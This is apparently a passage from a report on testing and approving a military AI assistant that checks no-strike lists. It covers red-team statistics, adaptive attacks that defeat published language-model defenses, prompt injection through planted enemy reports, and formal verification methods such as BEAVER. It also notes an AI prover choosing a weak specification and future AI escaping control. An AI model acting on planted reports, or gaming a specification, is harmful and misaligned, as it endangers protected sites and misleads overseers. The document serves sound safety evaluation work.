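Evaluators should report how many campaigns succeeded and how much effort the first success took. Suppose ten teams get 40 hours each, and two succeed after five hours each. Averaging only the successful teams' times gives five hours, which ignores the 320 hours the other eight spent without success. Dividing the total of 330 hours by two successes gives 165 hours per success. That estimate is fair if the chance of success is the same in every hour, but both successes came early, which suggests that some teams knew something useful that the others didn't. Evaluators should therefore publish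 all ten times and record the unsuccessful teams as "more than 40 hours".

The share of attempts that succeed can fall while the number of vulnerable scenarios rises. When Anthropic added filters to Claude Mythos 5 in a test on coding tasks, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The rise may be due to chance, but an evaluator who saw only the first figure would have concluded that the filters helped.

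### What a clean result means

Suppose 200 independent campaigns against the assistant, each a week long, all fail. The bound comes from the same formula as for ordinary queries:

1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%

If none of 200 independent red-team campaigns succeeds, then at 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of campaigns of that kind would succeed. If the 200 campaigns are so similar that they provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the bound rises to 26%.

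Even at the better figure of 1.5%, an enemy who ran 50 such campaigns would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. If the command expects ten enemy campaigns a year and will accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, it needs about 3,000 test campaigns without a success. If one person spends a week on each, 200 campaigns take about four working years and 3,000 take more than 60.

The 1.5% applies only to attackers with the same skill, knowledge, tools and time as the red team, which is a more serious limit than the sample size. Running more campaigns with the same sort of team can't extend the figure to a better attacker. Evaluators can sample ordinary queries from the planners' records, but they have no such source for future attackers.

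### Defenses that met an adapting attacker

A defense that stops nearly every attack in one test can fail against a different attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models against well-resourced attackers who adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attackers raised the rate above 90% for most of the defenses. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

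The original tests may have accurately measured resistance to the known attacks they used, but it was a mistake to treat that as resistance to attacks in general. A military evaluator makes the same mistake by running a vendor's list of old attacks and counting the failures.

A public competition also suggests that enough effort will break any current model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, but success rates differed sharply, and the more capable models were not always more robust. A command can therefore use red-team results to choose between models, even if none is safe against every attacker.

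Newer models appear harder to attack. In Anthropic's coding tests, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Anthropic describes the test as generous to the attacker, who could practice on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. But the attacker had practiced on earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5, so the true gap between the two models may be smaller.

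*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defenses, follows a reporting rule that military testers could copy. Every figure in the study comes from an attacker who knows the defense, and the study identifies the one defense it lacked the resources to test this way. The same rule should apply after engineers block an attack that a red team found, so the next teams should know about the repair and try to get around it.

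Evaluators also have to repeat the ordinary tests after each repair, because an assistant that answers "check by hand" to every suspicious query may miss its 80% target.

### Military practice and SABER

The military was slow to test AI against realistic attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, found that research on attacks relied on standard datasets that poorly represented real operations. Defenses worked against known attacks but not new ones, and greater robustness often came with worse performance. The study also found that little was known about how attacks affect people and AI working together. It dates from before the military gave language models to much of its staff, and most of its examples concern recognizing objects in images. Its finding about defenses has held up, since Nasr and colleagues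 found the same weakness in language models two years later.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to fill part of this gap. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". The program is meant to build a red team that can serve as a model, combining attacks on AI with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and physical deception. It has two nine-month exercises, the first against a self-driving ground vehicle and the second against a drone.

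SABER's design follows several of the rules for a good campaign. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will work at four levels of access, from white-box, with the most knowledge of the system, to hidden-box, with the least. The organizers will also measure how much computing power the team uses.

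Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the program's manager, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 8 kilometers an hour, so P is 0.4, and suppose T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the team then halves the time it takes to produce the attack, R rises by 26%, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. That increase exceeds the 20% improvement that the program requires by its third experiment. An official deciding whether to field the vehicle would need to see P, T and C separately.

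SABER is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that the defense company BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract. On May 4, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, with field tests to follow. No results appeared to have been published by early December. Some may never become public, because the program handles secret information and DARPA must approve every publication.

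The results would be only indirectly useful for the no-strike assistant, because SABER excludes language models. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian explains that industry is already red-teaming language models but is not focused on older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. That is a reasonable way to divide research money, but DoD Manual 5000.101, which requires adversarial tests, also excludes generative AI. An approving official could therefore have only the vendor's own red-team results.

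### The closed-network argument

Some people will object that these results come from public chatbots, which anyone can attack repeatedly, while military systems run on closed networks with vetted users. The National Academies found in 2023 that attacks requiring free access to a model were unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection when they make repeated attempts.

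The argument is right about the number of attempts. An outsider with five blind attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, has a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% for 1,000 attempts. A closed network also makes it much harder to steal the model or alter the no-strike list. It does less to control the source of the text the assistant reads.

| Point of entry | What a closed network prevents | What stays open |
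|---|---|---|
| Operator text | Queries from strangers | Insiders, stolen accounts and planners who unknowingly paste in hostile text |
| Retrieved documents | Direct changes to stored files | Hostile reports that staff import from outside |
| Intercepted messages | Very little | Messages that the enemy wrote for others to intercept |
| Sensor reports | Tampering with the data link | Decoys and camouflage in front of the sensor |
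| Model and training data | Changes after installation | Changes made before the model reached the network |

Intelligence staff deliberately collect enemy messages and local news, so a network that blocked everything an enemy could have written would be of little use to them. A planner who has been vetted as trustworthy can still paste an untrustworthy report into the prompt. Anthropic warns that one hostile document can affect every system that reads it, even if the attacker doesn't know which systems those are.

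An enemy can also practice on a model it has access to. The National Academies acknowledged that attacks developed this way may work on a protected model. CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. If the assistant uses a commercial model, an enemy may be able to rent the same model or a closely related one. Suppose 1,000 attempts on the rented model give the enemy a 63% chance of finding an attack that works, and such an attack has a 30% chance of also working on the assistant. A single planted report then has a 19% chance of succeeding, compared with 0.1% for a single attempt without practice.

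A closed network is a good reason to give red teamers playing outside attackers few attempts and no feedback from the live system. It does not justify skipping the red team or barring these red teamers from practicing on a similar model. Evaluators should also run some campaigns with full access, in case the network's defenses fail.

The command can remove some of this risk by changing the software. The assistant could check the list without reading any retrieved reports. A separate step could then read the reports and change "unrestricted" to "check by hand", but never the reverse. With this change, a planted report that the Tarvin hospital had closed could not cause the site to be marked "unrestricted". The enemy could still slow planners down by planting reports that made them check many sites by hand, and could still attack through the question box.

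## What formal verification can prove, and where it stops

Two hundred failed red-team campaigns leave open whether a better attacker would succeed against the no-strike assistant. A *formal guarantee* would settle that for a defined set of inputs. It is a mathematical proof that a stated property P holds for every input x in a stated set S:

for every x in S, P(x) is true

A formal proof can show that a model satisfies a property P for every input in a set S. If S included every message an enemy could send, the enemy's skill would not matter. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside S or failures that P leaves out, so evaluators have to define S and P precisely before a proof is possible.

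### Interval bounds on two neurons

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In a common design, the neuron passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Interval bound propagation* performs this arithmetic on ranges of numbers instead of single values.

Suppose a tiny network computes a score y from two inputs, and the software treats a site as protected if y is above zero. The network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

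h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The method finds a lower limit on y by subtracting the largest possible h₂ from the smallest possible h₁. The table shows this calculation for a narrow and a wide set of inputs.

| | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
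| Computed limits on y | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| True range of y | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

The computed limits always contain the true range, so if they satisfy the property, the network must satisfy it too. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out this principle for a broader family of methods. For the narrow set, y is at least 0.2, so the network classifies every input in that set as protected.

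For the wide set, the method fails to prove a property that is true. h₁ is lowest only when x₁ is 0.6, and h₂ is highest only when x₁ is 1.0, but the calculation combines these values as if they could occur together. A verifier can fix this by dividing the range of x₁ into four equal parts. The lower limit on y is then 0.1 in each part, which proves the property for the whole set.

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation, because cutting the range of each of 20 inputs in half gives about a million cases. The excess width also tends to grow from layer to layer, so a method that works on two neurons can give limits too wide to be useful on a deep network.

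### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

In the best-known early success, Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of 45 small neural networks in 2017. The networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Engineers could state this property exactly because distances, angles and speeds are numbers with known ranges.

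The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which the same networks are now a routine exercise, with a limit of about two minutes per property. The table compares these networks with some of the others in the contest.

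| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | No wrong advice in stated situations |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Large photograph classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label |

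The best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The people who propose problems choose networks and time limits with the tools in mind, so this 94% success rate does not apply to neural networks in general. Current language models, most of which are transformers, have billions of parameters. The two transformers tested had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of photographs correctly.

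Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-place tool returned 94 such answers, and the winner returned one. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. An official who receives a "verified" label should therefore ask which tool produced it and whether anything else has checked the result.

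Researchers are still working on separate layers of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full model, so they analyze GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one layer at a time. For each layer, they prove how closely a simpler, more readable network matches it. To combine these proofs into one for the whole model, every possible output of one layer must lie within the set of inputs assumed for the next. At layer 6, the assumed set was only about a fifth of the size needed.

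*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar limit. With input changes of 0.001, its method certified the behavior of GPT-2's second attention layer in 47.9% of 480 cases, compared with 0.2% for an established method. This is progress, but a proof about one attention layer does not show what the model will answer.

### Why text is harder

If a planner's query has 20 words, and each could be any of five allowed choices, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible queries. A thousand copies of the assistant, each taking two seconds per reply, would need about 6,000 years to answer them all.

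A verifier can try to check all 95 trillion sentences at once. Software turns each word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before the network processes it. Ladner and Althoff draw the smallest convex shape around the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, then combine the shapes for all the words. The result contains all 95 trillion sentences, but also infinitely many points that correspond to no sentence. If the network fails only at such points, the verifier cannot complete the proof, even though no real query is dangerous.

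Long texts can make these limits worse. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests interval bounds on small models that classify film reviews. On two common designs, the largest change the bounds could certify shrank sharply as the distance within the text grew, but on two others it did not. This matters for military use because a planner who pastes in a radio log puts thousands of words between the start of the message and the question.

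Sometimes no verifier could succeed, because the property is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 predicted a different next token in 21% of tests. A changed prediction is not necessarily an error, but it rules out any proof that the output stays the same.

Defining the set of sentences is a separate problem. A synonym dictionary includes some substitutions that change the correct answer and omits others that preserve it. It may list "factory" for "mill", which turns Mill Road into a different street. It will not list "the old barracks" for "Tarvin District Hospital", so even a proof covering all 95 trillion sentences would miss the most dangerous wording in the example.

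The contest's sentence classifier has a related gap. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned them into embeddings and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The tools then had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the embeddings. It also may not cover a rewording that the designers didn't generate, because its embedding may fall outside the box.

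### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* treats the model as a black box, so it works at any size. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the returned answer cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

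R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. If 99% of the noisy copies get the top label and 1% get the runner-up, R rises to 1.16.

The certificate is statistical because the software can only estimate pA from a finite number of noisy copies. It uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the estimate. If all of 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA at 95% confidence is 99.7% and the radius is 1.37. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to 2.01.

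The guarantee covers the system that takes the vote, not the model inside it. If evaluators certify the smoothed assistant and the command then fields the ordinary one, which answers each query once, the certificate doesn't apply. Fielding the smoothed version costs more. At one cent per run and 1,000 runs per query, the 24,000 queries a year about listed sites would cost $240,000. Zhou and colleagues add that the smoothed system is only as accurate as the original model on altered inputs, and that the method mostly applies to classification.

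Words can't be changed by adding a little noise, so versions for text hide or replace words at random. Suppose each copy of a 20-word query keeps five random words and hides the rest, and 85% of the copies get the answer "listed". An attacker who changes one word affects only the quarter of the copies that kept that word, so at least 60% will still get "listed", and "listed" will win the vote. If the attacker changes two words, the answers for 45% of the copies could change. Only 40% are then certain to get "listed", so the result is no longer guaranteed. Such a system would also work poorly as an assistant, because many copies would be missing the name of the site.

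*CluCERT* (2025) adapts the method to large language models by replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, or with words that have similar embeddings. It also removes words that carry little information, and the certificate applies to the shortened query. That could be dangerous when someone is checking a no-strike list. If the filter removed "former" from "Is the former Tarvin hospital on the no-strike list?", the query would be about a different building.

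Smoothing, like comparing repeated replies, can't detect an error that the assistant makes every time, and it would certify that error as stable.

### BEAVER: bounding one prompt's replies

When software samples a language model's reply at random, almost every possible reply has at least a tiny probability, so it is usually impossible to prove that the model never produces a bad one. Verification has to prove a limit on query risk instead. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such limits for one prompt at a time. It gives both a lower limit and the upper limit needed for approval, whereas Nazeri and colleagues' tree search gives only a lower limit.

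The program works through the model's possible replies in order of probability:

1. It starts with an empty reply, so the query risk could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. It picks the most probable reply that it hasn't resolved yet.
3. If that reply is unfinished, the program runs the model once and adds a branch for each possible next token, with its probability.
4. If the reply is finished, a checking program decides whether it violates the property.
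5. The program repeats this until every unresolved reply is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until it has used up its allowance of model runs.

At any point, the two limits are:

lower limit = total probability of replies that violate the property

upper limit = 1 − total probability of replies that satisfy it

Suppose the query is "NSL check, Tarvin dist hosp", with a true query risk of 0.001.

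| Reply resolved | Verdict | Probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| "Listed." | Safe | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| "Check by hand." | Safe | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "No match, check by hand." | Safe | 0.006 | 0 | 0.004 |
| "Unrestricted." | Failure | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |

The gap between the limits, 0.0034, is the total probability of the replies that the program hasn't reached. Unlike a confidence bound, these limits can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no program that extends one unfinished reply per model run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs than one that always takes the most probable reply first.

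The checker can be any program that reads only the finished reply and always gives the same verdict on the same text. It might search for a forbidden word, scan code for known flaws or use another model as a judge. For a query about a listed site, searching the reply for "unrestricted" would be enough. If the checker uses a judge model, the limits apply to what the judge flags, and the judge may be wrong.

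Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: revealing a real email address, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary request with instructions that pushed the model to misbehave. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was provably above 10% and safe if it was provably at most 10%. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

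| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

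The method works best on short, predictable replies. For email addresses, the average gap between the lower and upper limits was at most 4.3 percentage points. For toxic text, it was between 21 and 39 points. For example, Qwen3-4B's average probability of a toxic reply lay between 9% and 32%. Each prompt took about two minutes, and one or two graphics processors could finish all 300 in under 25 minutes.

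BEAVER certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many toxic-text prompts as a sampling method did, with far fewer model runs. This comparison favors BEAVER because the sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the exact probabilities of the different replies it drew. An evaluator who accepts 95% confidence can use 29 clean replies to show that the probability of a violation is at most 10%. At 32 tokens each, those replies take 928 model runs, compared with BEAVER's average of 538 on toxic text. The two approaches therefore need the same order of magnitude of model runs, and BEAVER's advantage is certainty about a single prompt.

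The bounds are far too loose for the no-strike assistant. To prove that a query's risk is at most 4.2 in 10 million, the program could leave no more than that fraction of the probability unresolved. To save time, it drops very unlikely tokens and counts them as unresolved. Even on the email task, the dropped tokens made up 0.15% of the probability, about 3,600 times that fraction. A stricter setting would drop less but take longer.

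Longer replies make this harder because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The tests capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens, but many current models first write out reasoning that can take thousands. To handle this, Wadhwa and colleagues sample a piece of reasoning and bound only the answer that follows it, so the guarantee is again partly statistical. In the coding task, 164 of 500 reasoning samples from one model included a draft that passed the security check, but in 80 of those the final answer was still provably risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the dangerous line, so the final answer did not necessarily depart from the draft.

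Like the tree search, the program needs access to the model's output probabilities. Its limits hold for the model's unmodified probabilities, so a military command that changed the sampling settings would have to run the program again.

### From one prompt to a population

Wadhwa and colleagues extend their analysis beyond single prompts by drawing prompts at random from a defined population, running BEAVER on each, and using the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the share that are risky. Llama-3.3-70B was provably risky on 279 of 300 toxic-text prompts, so at 95% confidence, at least 89.5% of the prompts in that population are risky for it. The population was all hostile prompts, so this figure does not describe ordinary use.

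The calculation counts undecided prompts as not risky, which is cautious when the goal is to prove that a model is dangerous. An official deciding whether to approve a model needs them counted as risky. Qwen3-4B looks best on toxic text, with 54 risky prompts, but BEAVER failed to prove it safe on 158 of the 300 prompts.

Suppose evaluators show that at most a share s of queries lack a proof that their query risk is t or less. Then:

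failure rate ≤ s + t

For the no-strike assistant, s and t together would have to stay below 4.2 in 10 million. Even if BEAVER proved that the query risk was practically zero for every query it tried, the evaluators would still need about 7.15 million random queries to bound s.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does in the world, not only about the text it produces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such a guarantee from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

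Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers can calculate whether a new bridge will stand because they know the loads and the strength of steel. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar knowledge for AI.

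For the no-strike assistant, a narrow specification might be that it never calls a listed site unrestricted. This specification concerns only the assistant's inputs and outputs, so it needs no world model. But the command ultimately wants to avoid attacks on protected places. Proving that would require a world model covering where those places are, how planners act on a reply, what the weapons do and how the enemy behaves.

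One objection is that nobody can specify harm precisely enough to verify its absence. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this, using the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute can also diverge from the real aim once a system optimizes for it. For example, a commander could fully comply with "no strikes on listed sites" and still strike hospitals by leaving them off the list.

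The battlefield is just as hard to model. Hospitals move, civilians shelter in barracks, and an enemy tries to make any model of the battlefield wrong. In Minab, missiles hit a school that a US database still labeled as a military target. A proof that used that database as its world model would have been valid but would not have prevented the strike.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 1,000 per day, that lower bound falls to 69% over a year. Keeping the total risk within the command's 1% would require a model that is wrong on no more than about one day in 36,000. Someone would have to establish that figure from observation, which raises the same statistical problem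 as testing the assistant.

Human behavior is too complex to predict, so one proposal is to list a set of possible human actions and prove that the system is safe under all of them. This avoids guessing probabilities, but it can lead to useless systems. If the set includes a planner striking any site the assistant calls unrestricted and an enemy moving patients into any building, an assistant can pass only by never calling a site unrestricted.

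They also argue that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. That argument concerns future systems that might escape human control. It doesn't help with the no-strike assistant, because a simple lookup tool can contribute to a massacre without being able to predict anything. A model could also predict well but be impossible for any human to check.

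Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a formal model at least requires people to write them down. Testing on last year's queries relies on next year's being similar, which testers often leave unstated. Evaluators can check a written assumption, such as "the list contains every hospital in the theater", and an official can reject it. This is a good reason for a command to write the model even if it never obtains the proof.

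### Cheaper proofs and the specification problem

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software because it required scarce specialists. Dalrymple and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI would take over much of this work, and in 2026 AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of several famous open problems in mathematics. The user doesn't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small program, which can be a few hundred lines long, checks every step.

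The effect has reached verification research, where skilled labor is becoming a smaller obstacle. Ladner and Althoff used AI to translate their own proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, which builds on years of research.

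Even a better AI prover can't prove a false statement. The assistant clears the old barracks, a listed site, in half of its replies, so no AI can prove that it never clears a listed site. Even a true statement about a trained network may have no short proof, because the network's behavior doesn't follow a simple rule. AI might find better methods for verifying such networks, but its success in pure mathematics is only weak evidence that it will.

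The specification problem also remains. Mathematicians usually agree on what a conjecture states before anyone tries to prove it, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of "a rewording with the same meaning" or "a place that the law protects". A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement matches what the military command meant. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, it might choose a specification that is easy to prove but slightly too weak. For example, an assistant that replied "clear to strike" for a listed site would still satisfy the specification "the assistant never replies 'unrestricted' for a listed site".

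AI can help people find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticize a proposed specification and to generate cases where two versions of it give different results. A military lawyer who can't read formal logic could still decide whether a field clinic that closed yesterday should count as protected. Cheaper proofs would make it worth spending more of the budget on questions like this.

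### Proofs about the code around the model

Evaluators can get strong guarantees today about the conventional software that surrounds a model, because programmers wrote its rules and its behavior can be proved from those rules. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine with a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials.

For the no-strike assistant, the most useful property concerns the check against the list. Let q be a planner's query, m whatever the model writes, and L the current list:

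for every q, m and L: if q exactly matches an entry in L, the software does not display "unrestricted"

The proof covers every possible m, so it requires no assumptions about the model. The property would still hold if an enemy planted a hostile report, someone tampered with the model or the vendor replaced it. Evaluators have to repeat any test of the model after an update, but they would not have to repeat the proof.

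Several other properties have the same form.

| Property | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The planner sees only "listed", "unrestricted" or "check by hand" | Any text the model writes | Whether the reply is right |
| Retrieved reports can change "unrestricted" to "check by hand", but never the reverse | Any report, including one the enemy planted | Attacks through the question box |
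| Only authorized staff can change the list | Any request from a user or the model | Stolen passwords |
| A list copy more than a day old never produces "unrestricted" | Any query | Whether the entries themselves are up to date |

Verified code still depends on the machine that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. For an office tool on a guarded network, such an attack is probably a smaller risk than a mistake in the list.

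Exact matching doesn't catch "the old barracks on Mill Road", but a different design could. The model could suggest a point on a map from the planner's words, and the planner would confirm it. Ordinary code would then compare that point with the recorded position of every listed site. The programmers could prove that the software never displays "unrestricted" for a point within 500 meters of one of those positions. The name used for the building would no longer matter, as long as the list recorded the hospital's position correctly.

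The model could still suggest the wrong point, perhaps a different barracks on another Mill Road, and a hurried planner might confirm it. A proof about the code can't rule out that mistake, so evaluators would have to measure how often it happens by watching planners use the map under time pressure.

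## From evidence to an approval decision

The command will accept no more than 4.2 wrong clearances in 10 million queries about listed sites. Its evaluators can't get the 7.15 million real queries they would need to show that the assistant alone meets this limit. They have a better chance of showing that the limit is met if the command adds a second check of the assistant's answers, because a planner then sees a wrong clearance only when the assistant errs and the check misses it.

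### Dividing the requirement between two parts

Suppose the second check is ordinary software that compares coordinates with the list. The planner copies the coordinates from the target file, so the model doesn't have to supply them. If a listed site lies within 500 meters of that location, the software replaces the model's "unrestricted" with "check by hand".

Let p be the model's failure rate and m the share of the model's failures that the check misses. Then:

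failure rate of the system = p × m

If the model answers 29,956 random queries without a critical failure, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000. The largest share of failures that the check may miss is then:

m = 0.00000042 / 0.0001 = 0.42%

To show this with 95% confidence, evaluators run the check on 714 of the model's failures, and it must catch all of them. Together, the two tests take 30,670 trials, about 233 times fewer than 7.15 million. Evaluators can also divide the work differently.

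| Limit for the model | Clean queries needed | Share of failures the check may miss | Failures it must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.042% | 7,153 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.42% | 714 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 4.2% | 71 |

The last row requires more queries than the 240,000 in the command's ten years of records, and the middle row requires about 15 months' worth.

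The model still has to be reliable to pass. At the failure rate in the Tarvin example, evaluators would expect about 21 critical failures in 29,956 queries. For a 90% chance of passing, the model must fail no more than about once in 284,000 queries.

In a dense town, however, many unlisted buildings stand within 500 meters of a hospital or school, and the check would require planners to review each one by hand. If more than a fifth of all queries needed this review, the assistant would miss its target of giving definite, correct answers to 80% of queries. A smaller radius would cause fewer false alarms but leave less room for errors in the coordinates.

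### Where the 714 failures come from

It takes about 7.1 million random queries to collect 714 failures from a model that fails once in 10,000 queries. Evaluators would save nothing by collecting the failures this way, so they have to get them from somewhere else, such as earlier versions of the model, a version that engineers have altered to fail more often, or the red team.

These failures must resemble the ones the fielded model will produce. A search by name that also covered the usual abbreviations would miss only the barracks wording, which appears in 0.1% of the Tarvin queries. On ordinary queries, the search would therefore seem well within the 0.42%. But that wording causes 73% of the model's failures, and the system would still fail 5 times in 10,000, about 1,200 times the limit. Evaluators who tried this search on 714 random queries would have a 49% chance of never seeing the problem.

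Because m is measured on the model's own failures, the calculation doesn't require the two parts to fail independently. But the test must reproduce whatever makes them fail together, and the most likely cause is shared data. Both parts might be tested with a current copy of the list but use yesterday's copy in the field. They would then clear any site added today. If 1 in 10,000 queries about listed sites concerns such a site, the system's failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, about 240 times the limit, however well each part did in its test. The check should therefore read the live list, and the software should answer "check by hand" whenever the list is unavailable.

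Each of the two bounds may be wrong 5% of the time, so evaluators can rely on both with only 90% confidence. To raise that to 95%, they need 36,887 clean queries and 880 failures without a miss. They have stronger evidence about the combined rate than about the two parts. A system exactly at both limits has a 5% chance of passing each test, and a 0.25% chance of passing both if the tests are independent. No other system with the same combined failure rate has a noticeably better chance of passing both. The separate bounds matter later, when the vendor replaces the model and the command keeps the check.

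A third check would further reduce the number of failures evaluators need. If the coordinate check only has to catch 95% of the model's failures, evaluators need 59 failures to test it, and 35 to show that a third check misses no more than 8.4% of what remains. But those 35 must have gotten past both other checks, which would happen about once in 200,000 queries, so finding them in ordinary traffic would again take about 7 million queries.

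### A human reviewer as the second check

Many commands would rather have a second planner review the assistant's replies than pay for more software. The reviewer has to meet the same standard, which is to miss no more than 1 in 239 wrong clearances.

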